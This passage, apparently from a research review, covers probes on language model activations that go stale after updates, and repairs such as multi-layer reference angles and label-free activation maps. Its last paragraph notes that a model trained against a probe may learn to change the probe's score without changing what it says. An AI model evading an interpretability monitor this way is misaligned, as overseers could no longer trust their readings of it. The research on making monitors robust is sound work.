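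Probes held up better when Bakker and Louizos replaced the raw activations with the angles between a prompt's activations and those of a fixed set of reference prompts, combined over six layers. These probes lost 3 to 4 points in the smaller model and no more than about 1 in the larger. When the angles came from one layer at a time, the probes for the larger model did worse than ordinary ones after most updates, so the gain depends on combining the layers.

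Duan also repaired stale probes without labels, by running the same prompts through the old and new models and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones. The frozen probe then reads the mapped activations. Of 216 selected cases, 111 needed repair, and all 111 met Duan's standard for success, which was regaining half of the lost AUROC or returning it to above 0.70. Maps fitted on mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes much worse, so the improvement did not come from the fitting procedure alone.

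Duan did not try such a map on truth probes, but it might help with the problem that the two-step test leaves open. If researchers fitted it on text unrelated to the falsehoods in the training data, it could undo the general drift. Any remaining change in the probe's score for those falsehoods would then be harder to attribute to a stale probe. But including the falsehoods in the fitting text might shift the new activations back towards the probe's old reading and hide that change.

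Probe readings can also go wrong in ways other than this kind of drift. Probes have scored below chance after reward training that did not target them. Training a model against a probe, by including the probe's score in the objective, can also make its readings unreliable, because the model may learn to change the score without changing what it says.
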